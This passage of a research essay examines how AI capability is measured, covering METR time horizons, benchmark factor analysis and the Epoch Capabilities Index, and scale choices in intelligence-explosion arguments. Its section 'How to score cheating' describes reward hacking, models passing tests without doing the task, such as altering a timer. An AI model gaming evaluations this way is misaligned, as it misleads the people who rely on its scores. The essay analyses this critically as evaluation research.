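An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. At 0.6 per halving of task length, reaching it takes 1.39/0.6 ≈ 2.3 halvings, which makes the task about one-fifth as long. So the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues also found that real models' 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth of their 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in their paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

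The two horizons are not independent measurements, because both are points on a curve with only two adjustable numbers, *h* and β. Suppose a new version of the model in the example does better on very long tasks and exactly as well on short ones. The fitted curve gets flatter, perhaps with a 50% horizon of 70 minutes and a drop of 0.5 per doubling. The 80% horizon would then be about 10 minutes, slightly shorter than before, although the model has not become worse at anything. METR acknowledges this problem and says a more flexible curve would be better for anyone with enough tasks to fit it.

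METR does not publish a 99% horizon, but it expects that one would show a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. Those trends are alike partly because they come from the same curve, which weakens the argument. Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 very diverse tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

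The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve. Difficulty for AI rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. The 80% horizon of 12 minutes in the example above falls within this flat stretch. If the stretch were completely flat, the model's success rate would be about 65% throughout it and would reach 80% only on tasks of less than a minute. That is an extreme case, but an 80% horizon in this stretch still depends a lot on the shape of the curve.

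Still, human time is a good guide to how difficult a task is for AI systems. Kwa and colleagues report a negative correlation, of magnitude 0.91, between the logarithm of a task's human time and the average success rate of all models on it. But human time does not account for all of the difficulty. After controlling for it, models still tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.40 between models.

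A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of about the same length as its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For someone delegating work, this is better than an even chance on every task only if they can tell in advance which tasks the model can do.

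### Whose time, and which average

METR thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because its testers, like new hires or freelancers, come to each task without the background knowledge that people usually have in their own jobs. Kwa and colleagues took five issues from one of METR's own code repositories and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. Three AI models succeeded on these issues as often as their horizons predicted when task length was based on the contractors' times, but less often than predicted when it was based on the maintainers' times.

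If a different group of people were slower on every task by the same factor, every horizon would rise by that factor. The contractors' times are the right ones for judging whether AI can replace a freelancer on a self-contained job, but they make AI look much better than a comparison with an engineer who knows the project would. A reported one-hour horizon is therefore incomplete without a description of the people whose times were used.

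Other choices would have made the horizons longer:

- **Failed attempts.** If a person gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes people like them more than six hours. METR ignores this because its testers often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the failures included, and the horizons rose by 28–47%.
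- **The type of average.** Arithmetic means would have raised average times by about 25%. In the earlier example of one hour and four hours, the arithmetic mean is 2.5 hours and the geometric mean is 2.

ErnestScribbler also considered a systematic error in human times as large as the typical variation between people, and found that it would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. If a published horizon were five hours, the true horizon could then be anywhere from about two hours to nearly twelve.

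Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results rest on a very small and biased sample of its peers. This objection applies more strongly to individual horizons than to the trend. ErnestScribbler's estimates of the speed of growth moved by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all human times by the same amount scales old and new models' horizons equally. An untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look too short relative to the short ones and could change the trend as well.

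### The January 2026 suite

In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks, TH1, with a suite of 228 tasks, TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the description or estimated length of another 53 (METR, 2026). Most of the removed or altered tasks had been confusing or easy to cheat on, or had scoring errors. METR also switched the software it uses to run the tests from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

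Horizons for the same models changed, sometimes by a lot. The values below are in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. They are from January 2026, before METR's March correction.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 [2.5–10.3] | 3.5 [1.6–6.9] | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 [4.0–16.1] | 3.6 [1.6–7.5] | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 [28–94] | 60 [32–106] | +7% |
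| o3 | 94 [48–165] | 121 [74–201] | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 [68–281] | 214 [117–480] | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 [110–1,268] | 320 [170–729] | +11% |

Only the later GPT-4's new value falls outside its old interval. But the values for older models went down and those for newer models went up, which makes growth since 2023 look faster. METR thinks this is probably because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them.

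The change of software had a smaller effect. On the original tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria than with Inspect. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was longer with Inspect, at 164 minutes compared with 122 with Vivaria, but the difference is well within the error bars. The horizon therefore partly measures the scaffold, and a model might do better with one that suits it.

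### Where the suite runs out

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. As models improved, fewer tasks remained that they couldn't do. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but people completed timed baselines for only five of them, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated.

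When a model passes most of the suite, its horizon depends on extrapolation, which is very sensitive to the slope of the fitted curve. For example, if a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and the suite has hardly any longer ones, several slopes may be plausible. The 50% horizon is about five hours if the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, nearly seven hours if they fall by 0.5, and eleven hours if they fall by 0.4. A few results on long tasks decide which of these slopes fits best.

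For the same reason, a small technical error can matter much more for the strongest models. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation (the penalty on extreme values). The correction lowered time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's post *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. *AGI Progress Journal* (akimakimov, 2026) recorded Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as 14.5 hours when the model entered the chart on 20 February. Two days after the correction, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave it as about 12 hours, 17% lower.

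The confidence intervals show the same problem. METR calculates them by bootstrapping, which means randomly resampling the task families, tasks and runs, refitting the curve, and repeating this 10,000 times. Some samples include few of the long tasks that the model failed, so little brings the curve down and the 50% point moves to a much longer task length. This is why the intervals for strong models are lopsided. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from about half the estimate to more than five times the estimate. David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the original paper, wrote of this result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

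These intervals treat the human time for each task as exact. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times makes the intervals 14% wider. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the intervals suggest, because all models face the same tasks, so a suite that happens to be too easy raises every horizon. But METR warns against reading anything into whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

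Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, but she thinks it shows faster progress than she had expected. In January 2026 her median forecast for the best horizon at year's end was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15, and by February Opus 4.6 had reached half the median. Her reading is reasonable because the estimate is more than twice that of the previous year's best model, and even the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is about equal to that model's estimate.

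In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", as The Decoder reported that month. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The figure therefore reflects the limits of the suite as much as the model's ability. The true horizon could be 17 hours or several weeks, and we can't tell from this figure how far Mythos Preview is ahead of Opus 4.6.

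### How to score cheating

AI systems sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, which AI researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to make a program faster might alter the timer instead. METR looks for reward hacking with keyword searches, language models and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores.

How cheating is scored matters a great deal when a strong model cheats on the few long tasks that determine where its curve crosses 50%, but hardly at all if cheating is rare or happens on tasks the model could easily have done honestly. METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gives the horizon as 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating is scored. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, while Opus 4.6's 12 hours is 12 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's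 one hour. METR does not consider the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, and two of the three are far above 16 hours, the point at which the suite stops being reliable.

No rule for scoring runs in which the model cheats is neutral. Counting them as failures measures how often the model does what it was asked to do, but may underestimate its ability, since it might have been able to succeed without cheating. Excluding them assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on its other attempts, which is probably too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. If they count as successes, the horizon includes skill at finding faults in METR's tests.

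### Training for the test

METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers don't train on them, deliberately or by accident, but the topics are public. Kwa and colleagues name several task families and describe the skills the suite tests, and METR has published a few tasks in full. Critics argue that this makes the suite easy to train for. A developer could have a model practise security puzzles and similar programming problems, and the model's horizon would rise by more than its general ability to do software work. The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so getting better at a few topics could move a leading model's horizon.

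A measured time horizon could overestimate real-world performance even if developers do not target METR's suite. They already train models extensively by reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check, and METR's tasks are of this kind. METR accepts this point, and says that it could avoid any overestimate only by building gradable tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies build for training, which is hard.

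In METR's reply, the note's author treats the slope of the long-run trend, and the forecast it gives, as the main result, rather than the horizon of any one model. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so errors at individual points have little effect on the slope. It hardly changes whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. If one company trained for the suite and doubled its model's horizon, only one point on the trend would move.

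This is a good answer to the worry about a single model, but it does not address a change that affects all recent models. If every leading developer began to train heavily on checkable software problems at about the same time, all the later points would be too high and the line would be too steep. The confidence intervals would not reveal this, because they come from resampling the same tasks and runs. Horizons would still correctly measure progress on this kind of task, but it would be a mistake to treat that as progress in software work more generally.

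METR has since begun to use other kinds of tasks. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models' abilities in AI research and development, and its full title adds that these are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

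Tasks like these are harder to train for, since reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. They also make the time horizon harder to calculate, because someone has to decide what counts as a useful evaluation, and the pass mark then depends on the graders' judgement.

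## Whether one number can describe a model's abilities

The ECI and the time horizon each place a model at one point on a scale of difficulty, so two models at the same point should do about equally well on any task. METR's November 2026 results give some reason to doubt this, since models kept improving at checkable software tasks but designed no useful AI evaluations. Psychologists have long studied whether a single number can describe a person's abilities, mainly with factor analysis.

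### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He put this down to a general factor, *g*, which is a single latent variable behind all the scores. In the simplest version of his idea, a person's score on test *j* is

z_j = λ_j · g + e_j

Here z_j is the score on test j, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and *g* is scaled the same way. The loading λ_j measures how strongly the score depends on *g*, and e_j is the part specific to that test, including luck. If the specific parts of two tests are unrelated, the correlation between the tests is the product of their loadings. For example, if four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the first two should correlate at 0.72 and the last two at 0.42.

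An analyst starts instead from the correlations and looks for loadings that reproduce them. Suppose the last two tests actually correlate at 0.70 because both use pictures. No four loadings can reproduce both this correlation and the others, so the analyst adds another factor for handling pictures.

Squaring a test's loading on a factor gives the share of the test's variance (the spread of its scores) that the factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.9 means 81%. Researchers often report the factor's share of the *common* variance instead, which is the variance that tests share with each other. This can make the factor seem more important than it is. If every test had a loading of 0.3, one factor would account for all of the common variance but only 9% of the variance in each test.

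### A dominant factor in AI scores

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked for a general factor in AI benchmark scores, after fixing four hypotheses and the threshold each had to pass. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, which runs the tests itself, so developers could not pick their best results. On 6 July 2026 its leaderboard had enough scores for 421 configurations, each a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. The main results use only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic, stand in for paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and instruction following.

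All the benchmarks correlated positively with each other, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, above the 50% threshold.

Zhu extracted three factors, although the data supported only one, because a single factor accounts for 100% of the common variance by definition. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu used parallel analysis, which compares each factor's eigenvalue with those from random data. An eigenvalue measures how many benchmarks' worth of variance a factor accounts for, out of twelve here. The largest was 9.53, far above the 1.79 that random data would rarely exceed. The second was 0.91, below the 1.57 that random data could reach in that position, so the rule kept one factor.

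The 74.5% figure depends on the method of analysis. It rose to 90.2% when Zhu kept one row per model instead of one per configuration, and to 94.5% with rank correlations. One factor dominates in every version, but there is no single correct value for how much.

Release date accounts for about half the variation in that factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then removed the time trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, expecting the largest factor's share of the common variance to fall by at least 15 percentage points. It fell by 14.9 points, to 59.6%, so Zhu reported that the hypothesis had failed. The narrow miss matters less than the uncertainty in the fall, whose 95% interval runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points. The 96 configurations are too few to tell whether removing the time trend weakens the general factor a lot or not at all.

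Zhu also tested whether one number is enough for prediction by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores. Three factors explained 81%, and the typical error fell from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. This improvement is small but statistically clear, and three factors also predicted the non-economic benchmarks slightly better on average. However, the improvement appeared only with linear methods. Methods based on decision trees gave the opposite result, but their predictions of the economic scores were worse overall.

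The data support only one factor, yet three factors predict better, because the first test requires stronger structure than the second. An extra factor has to account for more shared variance than random numbers would, which is difficult with 96 rows, whereas much weaker structure can improve a prediction. So a single number seems to capture most of what separates models on these twelve benchmarks, though it misses a little.

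Zhu's test of the single number was also fairly easy, because the other three economic benchmarks stayed in the set when one was hidden. Zhu did not run the harder test of hiding all four together. An ability like evading human control would be harder still to predict, because no benchmark in the set resembles it.

### Why studies find different numbers of factors

Other researchers have found between one and eight factors. According to Zhu's review of earlier work, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor across 591 models and 12 tests, with an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in 29 models and 27 tasks, and Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight in 60 models and 44 benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a single factor that accounts for 72% of the common variance.

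Part of the disagreement comes from the rule for how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, together with a threshold for the total variance explained. In Zhu's data, random numbers alone could produce an eigenvalue of 1.79. Noise produces larger eigenvalues when there are many tests relative to the number of models, as with 44 tests on 60 models. Some of the eight factors may therefore be noise.

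The factors found also depend on which tests are included. A factor is something that several tests share, so a set with four mathematics tests can produce a mathematics factor, but a set with only one cannot. If a set of benchmarks has only one persuasion test, anything specific to persuasion is included in that test's own term, e_j, along with luck. The lack of a persuasion factor in such a set is therefore not evidence either way about whether persuasion is a separate ability.

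Correlations between tests also depend on the range of models sampled. A sample that runs from very weak to very strong models will show high correlations between nearly all tests, because the strong models beat the weak ones at nearly everything. Among models of similar strength, differences in particular skills account for more of the variation.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six specific structures using answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models that covered six benchmarks. For each structure, they measured misfit, meaning how far the correlations it implies are from the observed ones. They also measured how well it predicted held-out answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

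| Structure | Misfit | Held-out prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability that drives six narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six separate but correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus an unrelated remainder for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, but the remainders may correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

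They prefer the version with a general ability and uncorrelated remainders. The version that lets the remainders correlate fits the data best but predicts much worse, which suggests that it is fitting noise. A general ability alone does reasonably well on both measures but is best on neither.

All six structures, including the preferred one, underestimate how strongly questions from different benchmarks are related. Some of the more flexible structures still fit well after Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled the questions between benchmarks. A benchmark's name, such as "reasoning" or "mathematics", is therefore a poor guide to what its questions have in common beyond the general factor.

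Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rises reliably with model size, measured by the number of parameters. *Quantifying construct validity* describes the same link, and Zhu reports that removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Both analyses use the Open LLM Leaderboard, so they do not confirm the link independently. Many of the leaderboard's entries are modified copies of a few base models, which makes the sample less varied than the number of entries suggests.

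### A general factor without a general ability

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests can correlate in this way when no general ability exists. For example, if each test draws on a random 50 of 100 independent skills, any two tests share about 25 skills (50 × 50/100). If every skill contributes equally to the spread of scores, the correlation between two tests is the number of skills they share divided by the number each test uses, which is about 25/50, or 0.5.

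A factor analysis of many such tests would find one general factor with a loading of about 0.71 on each test, since 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. That factor would be a rough count of how many of the 100 skills a person has, not a single ability. If each test drew on 80 skills, two tests would share about 64 and correlate at 0.8, almost exactly the average correlation Zhu found between AI benchmarks.

Test scores can also correlate because an outside factor affects all of them. Among children aged 4 to 14, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. AI models released later have had more computing power, newer data and better training methods, and developers try to improve them on many kinds of task at once. These shared improvements may explain part of the correlation between models' test scores. The link between the general factor and release date is consistent with this explanation,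 but also with a single ability growing over time.

Factor analysis cannot settle the question either, because it uses only the correlations, and all of these explanations can produce the same correlations. Better evidence would come from changing one thing about a model and seeing whether every score moves. Hardy and colleagues made a comparison close to this. Models with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had a much higher remainder on a test of following instructions and a lower one on MuSR, a test of "soft" reasoning. The MuSR result was less reliable, and the models differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that developers can improve some abilities while others stay the same or get worse.

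If one ability explains all the scores, a rise in the ECI is a reason to expect better performance at everything that ability affects, including deception. If Thomson's explanation is right, it is a reason to expect better deception only to the extent that deception uses the same skills as the benchmarks. For example, if deceiving people takes 50 skills and shares only 10 of them with a typical 50-skill benchmark, the two correlate at 0.2. A strong general factor among the benchmarks would then be a poor guide to models' skill at deception.

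### How far different rankings agree

If the ECI reflects something real about models, other ways of ranking them should give similar results. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) compared it with Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings like those used in chess. Across the 53 models with both scores, the correlation was 0.934 between the scores and 0.918 between the rankings.

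This agreement is good evidence because the two scales use such different data, one based on answers that are mostly right or wrong and the other on the preferences of visitors to a website. But the 53 models range from weak early ones to strong recent ones, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Among models with a quarter of the full group's spread in capability, the correlation would fall from 0.934 to about 0.55 if the scatter around the trend stayed the same. Visitors would therefore almost certainly prefer the stronger model when the gap is 20 ECI points, but a gap of two points is a weak guide to which one they would prefer.

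Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the models tested in academic papers lag behind the best available AI. The median paper tested a model 10.45 ECI points behind the best one at the time. To check whether their results depended on the scale, they also measured the lag on Chatbot Arena and the Artificial Analysis index, where it was also positive and growing.

Their third result did not hold on all three measures. For papers that tested a model when a stronger one from the same family was available, they calculated the gap between the two. The median gap was 12.63 points on the ECI and 112 on Chatbot Arena, but zero on the Artificial Analysis index. They do not know why. The index may be too coarse to separate some of these models, or they may have matched two versions of a model to the same entry. More than half of these papers involve the same pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so a tie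 between those two could largely explain the zero median.

Rankings are least stable at the top. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of by their leaderboard average, about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The top few places on a leaderboard thus depend heavily on things other than general ability, such as how well a model's training suits particular tests.

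### Models with the same score and different strengths

A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. In a 2025 article published by Epoch AI, Greg Burnham analysed essentially the same data that the ECI uses. According to Ho and colleagues, he found that two components accounted for most of the variation in benchmark scores. One was close to the ECI. Burnham called the other "Claudiness" because models that score high on it are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

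Ho and colleagues found the same pattern in their formula's prediction errors. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the formula underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score and overestimated that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which requires interpreting images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google on images.

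The formula usually works, and these errors are exceptions. One capability number per model explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These percentages are probably slightly too high, because the same scores were used to make the estimates.

Epoch AI has separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, which show such differences, but none for medicine, law or education. Gringras and Salahshoor note that the benchmarks behind the general ECI do not directly test those fields either.

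The same limitation applies to the argument about risk, because a general score can be a fair average of the abilities that people have tested and still be wrong about a particular one. Ho and colleagues found such errors on coding benchmarks, and coding is one of the abilities most relevant to AI improving itself. A forecaster who used only the general score would have underestimated how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixes software bugs.

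### People on the same scale

The claim that AI will become far more capable than humans requires putting people on the same scale as AI models, which is harder to do with a single number than comparing models with each other. Most people get nearly full marks on visual puzzles like ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on the science questions of GPQA. Many AI models show the opposite pattern.

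The ECI formula cannot reproduce this pattern. All its benchmark slopes are positive, so whoever has the higher capability should score higher on every benchmark. If the average person ranks above a model, the formula wrongly predicts that people will beat it at science questions. If the average person ranks below the model, the formula wrongly predicts that people will lose to it at puzzles.

A rebuilt version of the index, from late August 2026, deals with this by giving every test-taker four abilities instead of one. It includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, whom it treats as test-takers alongside the models. A benchmark's predicted score depends on a weighted sum of the four abilities:

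x = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d

Each θ is one of the test-taker's abilities, each *a* is that ability's weight in the benchmark, and *d* is the benchmark's difficulty. The S-shaped curve then turns x into a score that allows for guessing.

A made-up example with two abilities, puzzles and science, shows how the order of a person and a model can reverse between tests. The person has an ability of 2.5 in puzzles and −1 in science, and the model has 0.5 in puzzles and 2 in science. Both tests have a difficulty of 2. The puzzle test gives puzzles a weight of 2 and science a weight of 0.2, and the science test swaps these weights. The person is therefore expected to score higher than the model on the puzzle test but lower on the science test.

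| Test | Person's x | Person's score | Model's x | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 2.8 | 94% | −0.6 | 35% |
| Science | −3.5 | 3% | 2.1 | 89% |

(These scores leave out guessing, which would raise the lowest ones.)

The builders named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most, and the results as of late August 2026 were different for each one:

- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning.** The best models were above all nine groups of people. On GPQA Diamond, experts in the relevant field scored 81% and the best model 95%, while skilled generalists scored 22%, slightly less than they would get by guessing. The builders think this shows the breadth of what models can recall more than an ability to do science.
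- **Agentic capabilities.** On long tasks with many steps, the best models were about level with skilled generalists.
- **Fluid intelligence.** On abstract puzzles, the best models were probably ahead of average people and behind experts.
- **Legacy QA.** People came out ahead on older question-answering tests, but nobody had run the main ones on recent models, so this comparison says nothing about current AI.

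The rebuilt index predicts held-out scores much better than a version with one ability does. That comparison includes the puzzles that people find easy, which a single number was bound to predict poorly.

Its estimates are fragile, though. Only about 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six, which is very few for estimating four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. The results became stable only after the builders added two assumptions. One is that an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at all four abilities, and a committee at least as good as each of its members. The other is that each new release in a family of models, such as successive versions of Claude Opus, is likely to be better than the one before.

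Both assumptions have drawbacks. A chemist is not obviously at least as good as a generalist at abstract puzzles. The nudge towards improvement is a reasonable way to fill gaps in the data, but it builds some progress into the estimates. Anyone who cites this index as evidence that AI is improving should check how much of the improvement comes from scores rather than from the nudge.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the rest. In those four, the best models were still below average people on abstract puzzles, and people's abilities on agentic tasks were much lower than in the other six. So a question as basic as whether AI is better than the average person at puzzles had different answers in different runs.

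The ECI's builders also tried to place people on a scale with one ability. To do so, they had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy, including the visual puzzles, which lowers people's position. Leaving out the science questions instead would raise it, perhaps above every model. The "human level" on the ECI therefore depends on the choice of tests, so the index does not meet the requirement that a measure apply to humans and machines alike.

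The time horizon has a different problem. It is measured by how long tasks take people, but people have no obvious position on the scale. One could calculate a human horizon by counting the failed attempts that METR leaves out, but the result would partly measure how long METR paid people to keep trying. A horizon of 12 hours therefore does not show whether a model is above or below human level.

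People and machines can be compared on one ability at a time. GPQA scores, for example, give a clear comparison on graduate-level science questions. Such comparisons can be used to argue that AI will be "far more capable than humans" if the ability is specified, and the two abilities that matter most are AI research and escaping human control. The rebuilt index covers four abilities, but neither of these is among them. The closest is the agentic one, where the human scores come from only a handful of measurements.

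## What the units mean and what they show about the speed of progress

A single number is a fair guide to which AI model is stronger. The growth premise needs more than a ranking, because an intelligence explosion is a claim about how fast capability grows. It therefore matters what one ECI point or one hour of time horizon measures.

### Order, intervals and ratios

Hotel stars form an ordinal scale. A four-star hotel is better than a three-star one, but the step from three stars to four need not be as big as the step from four to five. Any other numbers in the same order would rank the hotels just as well.

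Degrees Celsius form an interval scale. Equal differences mean equal amounts of warming, but the zero and the size of a degree are conventions. Converting to Fahrenheit changes both, but a rise from 20°C to 40°C is still twice a rise from 20°C to 30°C. The only conversions that preserve such comparisons multiply every value by the same positive constant and then add a constant.

Lengths and times are measured on a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. Two hours is therefore twice as long as one hour, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because 0°C is not a true zero.

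Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear. In theory, it says, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. If the first claim is right, the ECI is an interval scale. But suppose someone replaces each score *C* with e^(C/20), which keeps every model in the same order:

| ECI | e^(C/20) | Step from the previous row |
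|---|---|---|
| 130 | 665 | |
| 140 | 1,097 | 432 |
| 150 | 1,808 | 711 |

The two steps were equal in ECI points, but in the new units the second is about 1.65 times the first. A steady rise of 10 ECI points a year would therefore be an acceleration in the new units. Choosing between these descriptions would require evidence that ECI points are the right units and the new ones are wrong.

### Where the equal steps come from

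The equal steps come from the S-shaped curve that turns capability into a score. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, successive one-unit increases in capability raise a model's score from 50% to 73%, then to 88%, then to 95%. The formula therefore counts the step from 50% to 73% as the same amount of progress as the step from 88% to 95%. This equivalence is an assumption of the formula rather than a finding about models.

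The benchmark scores can't confirm it afterwards either. Write K for e^(C/20) and L for e^(D/20), where D is the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. The ECI formula then becomes

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1/(1 + (L/K)^(20α))

Both versions predict the same score for every model on every benchmark, so data cannot favour one over the other. A model's score depends on the difference between capability and difficulty in the first version and on their ratio in the second. Chess ratings can also use either scale. On the Elo scale, a player with 100 more points than the opponent wins about 64% of the time, whatever their level. The same predictions follow if each player instead has a strength and the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two strengths.

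Even a curve that makes different predictions can be hard to rule out. Ho and colleagues refitted their data with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The line accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores and the S-curve for 86.4%, and the two did about equally well on held-out data. On the straight line, the step from 50% to 73% is more than three times the step from 88% to 95%.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a version of the argument for an intelligence explosion in which each machine designs a successor more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed margin. He points out that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails.

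Suppose four machines score 100, 110, 120 and 130, and each designs the next. Each new machine beats its designer by 10 points, as the argument requires. If we take the natural logarithms of the same scores, the gains shrink from 0.095 to 0.087 to 0.080, so the third machine falls short of a fixed margin of 0.095, although the machines are the same.

His answer is to accept only measures that agree well enough with the intuitive idea of intelligence. He also suggests defining superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. The time horizon looks more promising for this second approach than the ECI, which cannot support such multiples because it has no true zero.

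### Hours of human time and amounts of ability

A two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon, but a model with the longer horizon is not necessarily twice as able. Gregory Lewis argues this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He describes two steps of inference, first from a score to the thing the test measures, and then from that thing to what people care about. Loose relationships are enough to preserve the order of scores through both steps, but preserving the size of the differences requires relationships that are close to exact. For example, someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but nobody thinks they are 50% better.

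For time horizons, Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A doctoral student in mathematics can quickly answer an exam question that might take a non-mathematician weeks with the textbooks. Studies of human response times fit this idea, because differences in ability tend to multiply the time a task takes. METR's finding that outside contractors took many times longer than maintainers to fix the same code fits it too. If this is right, a model whose ability improves by equal steps will have an exponentially growing horizon because of how human completion times increase with difficulty.

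Using METR's own data, Lewis finds that the share of tasks a model completes rises almost linearly with the logarithm of its time horizon, by about six percentage points per doubling. The same progress therefore appears as a nearly straight line when measured as a score and as a steep curve when measured in hours.

Lewis's most striking argument is a reductio. If capability were proportional to METR's 50% time horizon, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would have been a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis concedes that this may be unfair, because estimates at the top of the range are very noisy, and on the 80% horizon the update is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. He also allows that the intuition against this conclusion could be wrong, since people hear loudness roughly logarithmically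 and perhaps judge ability the same way. The argument doesn't show that the logarithm is the true measure of ability, but it does show that treating ability as proportional to the horizon needs a defence.

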